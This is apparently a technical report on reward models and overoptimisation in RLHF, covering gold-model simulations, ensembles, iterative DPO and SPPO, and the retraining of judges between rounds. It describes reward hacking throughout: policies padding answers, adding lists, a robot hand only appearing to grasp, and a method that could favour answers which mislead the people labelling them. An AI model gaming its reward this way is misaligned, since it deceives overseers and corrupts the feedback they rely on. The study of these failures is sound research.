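The best-of-n results in *RewardBench 2* fit this. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. *RewardBench 2* also tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics, code and general chat. The models' benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87.

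With PPO, the relationship broke down. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and most of the 17 reward models also started from a Tulu model. Some were trained on prompts like those used for PPO, and others only on a Skywork collection with different prompts.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
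| From Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| From Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| From Tulu, unfamiliar prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| From Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Very poor reward models harmed the policy or improved it less. But among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point difference on the benchmark led to a difference of only about one point after PPO.

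The effect of the starting model is clearest when comparing two reward models trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The one built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored five points higher on the benchmark than the one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and 2.6 points higher with best-of-16. But the policy trained with it using PPO scored 5.9 points lower, and a smaller KL penalty did not close the gap.

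Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama network and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor fit even for a closely related policy. The PPO tests included only reward models that divide text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they did not cover more distantly related pairs. They also did not measure reward variance, so flat scores may or may not explain the poor fit. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying a successful reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

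Reward models with high benchmark scores don't always produce better best-of-n results either. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models recognise what an individual user wants from an answer. It used six reward models of about 1 to 20 billion parameters with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. With only six reward models, these correlations could easily be due to chance.

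### Errors that speed up learning

In April 2026, several of the same Princeton researchers refined the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). They show that the effect of a reward model's mistake depends on which answer it misjudges. A wrong score does little harm if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the score is below the policy's current average. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help.

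Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of the theory, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average:

- Best answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016
- Mediocre answer: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

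Training pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer about 18 times as strongly as toward the best one, and the policy may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training pushes the policy only toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time when the best answer is rare enough at the start.

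They used this idea to design a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, because training will not usually make such answers more common. They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's questions was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

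### What carries over to DPO and SPPO

The theorems about variance concern policy gradients, and Razin and colleagues leave methods such as DPO to future work. Comparing the wide and narrow reward models shows how the losses differ. For SPPO, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into win probabilities, an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, and η is 1,000, as in the original runs.

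| Method | Signal from the wide model | Signal from the narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Pull of 0.5 towards A | Pull of 0.005 towards A |
| DPO | A preferred to B | A preferred to B |
| SPPO | Target of +190 for A | Target of +2.5 for A |

DPO does not use the size of the gap between two scores, so close scores cannot weaken its updates. But when an imperfect ranker gives two answers nearly the same score, it is more likely to have them in the wrong order. Such a pair would have little effect on a policy gradient update, but DPO would still train on the ranker's label. Low variance in the scores may therefore cause DPO to learn from unreliable labels rather than to learn slowly.

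Choosing the best and worst of five answers is similar to best-of-n, so in iterative DPO a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers should matter more than the size of the gaps between its scores. ArmoRM's results fit this view. Its scores had lower variance than those of the five learned substitutes in the Pythia experiment, but its labels trained better policies than PairRM's did in the SimPO comparison.

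SPPO behaves more like a policy gradient here, since a ranker that gives every answer a win probability close to 50% produces weak targets. A larger η would strengthen every target, but prompts with clear winners would still dominate training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also keeps both answers' scores in the training data, so the size of the gap between them can matter too.

The reward model and the policy do not seem to need the same starting model in these loops. PairRM is built on DeBERTa, which is unrelated to Mistral, Llama and Gemma, yet training on its rankings improved all three on chat benchmarks. However, the PPO results in *RewardBench 2* come from a broader set of tests, and PairRM-trained policies often got worse at mathematics.

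### Reusing a ranker across policies and rounds

A ranker that worked well for one policy needs to be checked again for the next, even if the ranker hasn't changed. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the four public reward models had variances of 0.50 to 0.64 with Llama-3.2-1B SFT but only 0.26 to 0.34 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The Instruct model's answers were probably more alike in quality.

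The same thing can happen between rounds of a single run. SPPO's answers became slightly more alike with each round, which leaves a fixed ranker with smaller differences to detect. Sampling more answers, or using a higher temperature, may restore some of the spread. Adding random noise to the scores also raises their variance, and *ReDit* (2025) reports that it speeds up reinforcement learning when rewards take only a few values. But the noise is unrelated to which answer is better, so in iterative DPO it would mainly reorder answers with similar scores at random.

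Checking the spread takes little time. Razin and colleagues used ten answers to each of 500 prompts. At the speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, PairRM could compare every pair of answers to each prompt, in both orders, in about 15 minutes. Checking accuracy also requires trusted labels, preferably on the best-and-worst pairs the loop would train on. At $0.67 each, 500 human comparisons would cost $335. That many comparisons are enough to distinguish a ranker with 60% accuracy from a coin flip, but not from a ranker with 63% accuracy.

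## Simulations with a known true reward: how quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to rate a policy's answers repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a simulation at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the policy's score from the large model rose and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising. Tao and Li, and Razin and colleagues, later used the same kind of stand-in, called a gold reward model.

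### The gold-reward design

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train language models on human preferences. The main experiment had four steps:

1. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always became the preferred answer. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served as a test set.
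3. Small reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000.
4. Gao and colleagues optimised the policy against each small model, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both models' scores.

They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a confused description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado description at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48.

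### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. α mostly describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how much the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient in DPO.) The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

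The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a score of 1 at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, so reaching this peak takes about 147 answers. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers.

The same formula gives a rough picture of iterative training. Suppose that in each round the policy learns to write exactly as well as the best of its five answers, according to the reward model. Choosing the best of five again in the second round is then equivalent to choosing the best of 25 from the original policy, and the third round is equivalent to the best of 125. With the same invented constants:

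| Rounds | Equivalent n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 625 | 5.44 | 2.33 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 8.66 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 13.48 | 3.67 | 0.30 |

The nine-round SPPO run also peaked in its third round, but the match is a coincidence because the constants are invented and real training only approximates best-of-five selection. The table does show how the effects of mild selection build up over several rounds, with most of the gain coming early and the decline speeding up.

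For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times d. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak score is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If β is 0.35 instead, the peak score is 2.2, at a KL divergence of 41. Reducing β by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at the peak but raises the peak score by only a quarter.

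KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise. Best-of-n only selects among answers from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold scores against the small model's scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

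Later work supports this caution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. On safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, so some of the KL divergence from training with these three methods gained no reward.

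### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model would not be enough to make quality fall. Suppose its score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If an answer scores s points above average, its expected true quality is above average by

s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, but a higher score still means a better answer.

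Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature that usually accompanies quality, such as length, may not do so in extreme answers. If the reward model badly misjudges the top 1% of answers by its own score, the highest-scoring of five answers comes from that group 5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 147 comes from it 77% of the time.

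The true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point seems too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the reward model's scores and those above the 99.99th. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 9% for n = 1, 70% for n = 30, 10% for n = 1,000 and almost 100% for n = 100,000. The limit of one turning point does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction only once as the reward model's score rises.

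### Reward-model size and training data

Policies optimised against larger reward models reached higher gold scores and overoptimised less. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. With a larger reward model, the gold score therefore peaked further from the initial policy and at a higher value.

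More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement over training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better result. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data.

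Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each small model, they found the best n, up to 8,192. The gold score at that n grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

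The peak gain grows very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The theory behind the formula also suggests that the best KL budget grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would raise that budget by about 2.3 units.

The formula fits much better than one in which gains grow with M or √M. It is harder to distinguish from plain log M, which fits almost as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They did not train a policy against the small models.

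### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This is reassuring for loops in which the policy is much larger than the reward model, because it suggests that a stronger policy does not exploit a weak reward model's errors sooner. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

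The KL penalty helped less than is usually claimed. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of ending training early, because the policy stopped moving away from the initial model sooner. The penalty also raised the small preference model's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score.

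Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tang and colleagues added a penalty to SPPO that raised its win rate by seven points in the third round, before the unpenalised run had begun to decline. The penalty must therefore have done more in that experiment than stop training early.

### The same pattern with DPO

DPO on a fixed dataset can overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is wide enough. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than using a gold score.

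Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With looser constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

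The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. A policy trained with DPO also acts as its own implicit reward model, so making the policy larger improves the reward model too. This explains the apparent conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how often the policy produces answers missing from the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy also does so. That could mean producing each half the time, or each 1% of the time and C, which is not in the data, the other 98%. Iterative DPO reduces this risk by sampling new answers in every round, so if the policy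 drifts towards C, the judge will soon be given C to rank. Whether that helps depends on how well the judge ranks C.

### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: take the mean score, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The third rule is

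score = mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In this invented example, λ is 0.5 and the sound answer is truly the best:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Poor, overrated by all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

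The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because one large error outweighs four reasonable scores. The other two rules rank these answers correctly. None of the three rules catches the third answer, since all five models give it similar scores.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five small reward models, trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

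In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single model with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Quality never fell under the lowest-score and penalty rules, even at n = 12,500, but it fell under the mean rule when the labels were noisy. Increasing the ensemble from four models to five made little difference.

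Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which barely lowered performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The gains from ensembles persisted with larger reward models or more training data.

Running five reward models takes five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by using one shared network with three output layers, each producing its own score. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the paper reports less overoptimisation than with a single score. But the three scores depend on almost the same network, so they may share many errors.

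### Why shared errors survive

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on real preference data, mostly human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned each copy five times with different random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

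The models disagreed much more about the answers they selected. When two reward models came from different pretraining runs, they chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run had more errors in common, so an ensemble drawn from different runs worked better. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the win rates against the starting policy were:

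| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

These wins are based on scores from a larger T5 reward model. The choice of combining rule usually made little difference, and the plain mean was often among the best. By contrast, the mean failed in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

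Under reinforcement learning, the policy exploited errors shared by every reward model, even in the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict.

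Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same condition for success in theory. They prove that a growing ensemble approaches the results of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only makes the ensemble reproduce that bias more precisely. They also show that the harm can grow exponentially with the size of the error divided by the KL coefficient β, because the ideal policy contains the factor e^(r/β).

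In the loops this report covers, five copies of PairRM trained with different seeds would therefore probably help less than five rankers trained from different starting models on different data. But rankers all trained on UltraFeedback would still share GPT-4's preferences.

### Does a cautious start help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy close to its starting point during offline training made further training against a reward model less safe. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then continued training each version against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

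Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward models' score had grown more than accuracy, relative to where each began. The total was 31 for the least conservative policy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative. They argue that conservative training makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve and pushes it towards the reward models' errors.

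The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The strength of the KL penalty in the later training also depended on the level of conservatism, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the cautious start. The measure also ignores periods when accuracy had grown more than the reward score, which is the reverse of reward hacking, and these periods made up most of the training.

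The explanation has problems too. The three policies' answers had almost equal entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. The paper's proposition is that more conservative training lowers entropy, but the conclusion of the proof in its appendix is that entropy stays the same or rises. The experiment is a reason to test whether cautious starting policies make later reward hacking worse, but it does not establish that they do.

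### How far a gold model can stand for people

A gold model is inexpensive and consistent, but it makes mistakes. In the sponge riddle, the small reward model gave its highest score among 30,000 answers to a description of a pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55 and the correct answer at 0.48, so the simulation counted a worse answer as an improvement.

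Such mistakes matter more when the gold and small models have a common origin. Gao and colleagues built all their reward models on GPT-3 models, so the gold and small models may have shared errors that the gold score could not reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared two evaluators. The larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the small ones, detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. A gold model from the same family as the small models may therefore make quality appear to peak later than it does.

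People are also less consistent than a gold model that always prefers the answer with the higher score. Coste and colleagues' reversed labels imitate random disagreement, but people can also disagree because their values or knowledge differ. A gold model also reduces quality to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reward hacking begins with this compression, because very different answers, such as a valid proof and an invented one, can receive the same score. In a gold-model simulation, the small model only has to imitate a single score, so the simulation leaves out the harder step of turning human goals into that score.

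Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between what people choose and what they want. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model could predict the evaluators' choices perfectly and still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Quality as judged by GPT-4 also rose and then fell outside these simulations, both in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with human comparisons and in the nine-round SPPO run with PairRM as the judge. GPT-4 is also a substitute for people, but it is not from the family of models trained in either experiment.

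The location of the peak is much less transferable because it depends on the reward model, its data and the training method. The learned score does not clearly show when quality begins to fall. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best n for best-of-n, but it needs true ratings for a sample of answers. Developers running several rounds of training also need true ratings, which they can get by saving the policy after each round and having people compare the saved versions. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons could also move the peak, but none of the fixed-judge experiments here tested this.

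## Retraining the preference model between rounds

A frozen preference model has the same errors in the last round as in the first, so every round gives the policy another chance to exploit them. After a round, developers can collect preferences between the latest policy's answers and retrain the preference model on them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) included this option. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that Anthropic used it with human labels for the assistant it described in 2022, because its reward models had seen too few very good answers. Meta also collected new human preferences between rounds for Llama 3.

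### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues measured what retraining achieves, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new judge, always built from the same starting network, learned from the comparisons.
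3. PPO trained the policy against this judge for 6,000 steps.

The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four seeds. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies moved far from where they started, in some runs past a KL divergence of 200. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6.

In the first round, the preference model had been trained only on the starting policy's answers, as a frozen one would be. The gold score collapsed as training went on and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. When the policy was reset to its original version each round, by the fourth round the gold score stayed positive even at those divergences. However, Wolf and colleagues did not run four rounds with the original preference model, so only the first round tests one that has not been retrained.

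Training the judge on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Part of this advantage must come from having more data. The pooled judge had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, while the first judge had only 1,000, below the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' simulations. But more data doesn't explain all of the advantage, because a fourth-round judge trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round judge, which had the same number.

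The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The average scores from the judge and the gold model moved closer together with each round, but at large KL divergences the two models' score distributions still drifted apart, which a comparison of averages can hide.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the latest judge with those from earlier rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging the networks' parameters to make a single judge. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the parameters brought no clear gain over using only the latest judge. At 160 million, the average score and the lowest score did much better and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both rules require running up to four judges on every answer, while pooling requires only one, and its extra training takes little compute when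 the judge is this small.

### Restarting the policy or carrying it forward

Retraining the preference model does not correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the previous version. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round: the original fine-tuned policy, the policy from the previous round, and a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters.

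Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even with a new judge each time. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted improved in every round when the judge's data was chosen the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy almost never writes a good answer, even an accurate judge has little to reinforce. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

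Snorkel and SPPO had neither safeguard, because they started each round from the previous round's policy and kept PairRM frozen. Their rounds optimized the policy much less than 6,000 steps of PPO would, which may be why SPPO's decline began only after the third round. If Wolf and colleagues' result also applies here, it would be risky to retrain PairRM after the eighth round and continue from the eighth-round policy. Restarting from the third-round policy or the original Mistral would be safer.

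Restarting the policy discards the computation spent on earlier rounds, so it is worthwhile only if the new round adds something. A restart with PPO and a frozen judge would mostly repeat the first round. With DPO, the restarted policy can still learn from the better answers written by the policy trained in the previous round, as in the second round of Xu and colleagues' early experiment. Anthropic restarted its policy in every round, but used a new judge each time.

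### How the policy affects its judge's training

When developers retrain the preference model on the policy's answers, the policy determines which answers the preference model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can reinforce the preference model's errors, and they call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

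Suppose a simple preference model scores an answer as w times its length, and w starts at 1. The policy can write a concise answer or a padded one. After each round, people accurately rate the policy's answer, and retraining fits w to their ratings.

| Answer | Length | True quality | Score at first (w = 1) | Score after training on padded answers (w = 1/3) | Score after training on concise answers (w = 2) |
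|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Concise | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Padded | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The first judge gives the padded answer 3 points, so the policy learns to write it. People rate it at 1, and retraining lowers w to 1/3. The judge now scores the padded answer correctly but still ranks it above the concise one. The policy no longer writes concise answers, so no new rating exposes the mistake. The loop has settled on the worse answer, even though the judge looks accurate on everything the policy writes.

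Taking the retraining into account would change the choice from padded answers to concise ones, because after retraining, a policy that writes padded answers earns 1 point and a policy that writes concise answers earns 2.

Gauthier and colleagues express this with calculus. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the judge's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the judge that results from training on the answers of policy θ. The policy's result after retraining is then F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the chain rule splits its slope into two terms:

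dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

When the preference model, or judge, is retrained between rounds, the gradient of the policy's score has two terms. The policy term measures how a change in the policy affects its score under the current judge. Ordinary training uses only this term. The steering term multiplies the effect of the policy on the retrained judge, dφ*/dθ, by the effect of the judge on the policy's score. If the judge is permanently frozen, dφ*/dθ is zero and the steering term disappears.

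The steering term helps only to the extent that the labels are right. If people also overrated the padded answer, giving it 3 points, that answer would win with or without the term. Under the derivation, answers also receive a bonus for pushing the judge towards overestimating them. A method that anticipates retraining could therefore favour answers that mislead the people who supply the labels.

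### Correcting for the steering term

Calculating the steering term exactly would mean inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each of the judge's parameters. Gauthier and colleagues propose an approximation, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds a multiple of the following correction to each answer's score:

correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖².

Here r is the judge's score and U is the answer's true quality. The last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the judge's parameters. The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises the scores of underrated ones. In the example, it is +1 for the concise answer and −18 for the padded one. Multiplying the corrections by 0.2 and adding them to the original scores gives 1.2 and −0.6, so the concise answer scores higher.

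This formula requires the answer's true quality, which developers do not know. A second version estimates the correction by subtracting the answer's old score from its new score after the judge's most recent update. If the update lowered the score, the old score was probably too high.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions, adapted to pairwise preferences, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The judge was a smaller DeBERTa model than the one PairRM uses, and they trained only its final layer. For each of 500 UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight answers of at most 32 tokens from the policy, and training reinforced the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the original Llama model, used in place of human raters, compared the chosen answer with a reference answer, and they trained the judge on the result.

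Qwen3.5-9B then compared the finished policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA:

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate, without ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correction from true preferences, against no correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction, against no correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction from true preferences, against estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

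The 63.2% figure overstates what a developer could expect. The version that achieved it used the stand-in's preferences for all eight candidates, while the uncorrected method received one label per prompt. A developer with that many trusted labels could choose the best candidate directly.

The estimated correction is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once. The estimate correctly identified whether the judge was overrating or underrating a candidate about 93% of the time.

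The stand-in rates an answer by the probability the original Llama model assigns to it, so the correction may work partly like a KL penalty that pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Some of the gain may also come from declining to answer. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, the policy trained with true preferences replied that it could not provide the information, which avoids the penalty the referee was told to give for confident falsehoods. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the untrained model or a frozen judge, so it does not establish that the uncorrected policy had collapsed.

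### Why one loop improved and the other collapsed

The clearest collapse in Gauthier and colleagues' work occurs in simulations without a language model, where a list of ten numbers represents an answer. These simulations differ from Wolf and colleagues' most successful set-up in several ways:

| | Wolf and colleagues' best set-up | Gauthier and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's training data | Comparisons from every round | The latest 50 answers |
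| Judge's training | A new judge each round | Small updates to the same judge |
| Judge's size | 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units |
| Policy | Restarts each round | Continues |
| Labels | From the gold model | Exact true quality |

When Gauthier and colleagues widened the judge's layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared. With the small judge, keeping every past answer in the training data also brought the policy close to the best answer, while keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results with pooled data and found larger judges more robust. Their least successful set-up, which used a continuing policy and only a sample of past comparisons, most resembled the simulation that collapsed.

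The padded-answer example shows why size and memory both matter. With only one parameter, the judge ranks the padded answer first even if its training data includes both answers, because the best fit is w = 0.5. With a second parameter, a, the score becomes a + w times the length. The judge can then fit both ratings exactly, with a = 2.5 and w = −0.5, and it ranks the concise answer first. But if its data includes only padded answers, training may not produce those values.

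Alignment collapse therefore seems to be a risk of retraining a limited preference model only on recent answers. Neither paper shows whether a preference model of PairRM's size is large enough to avoid it on ordinary chat prompts.

### The cost of fresh labels

Both retraining schemes need trustworthy labels in every round. Outside a simulation, those labels would have to come from people or a stronger model, so the preference model would no longer be the only source of feedback.

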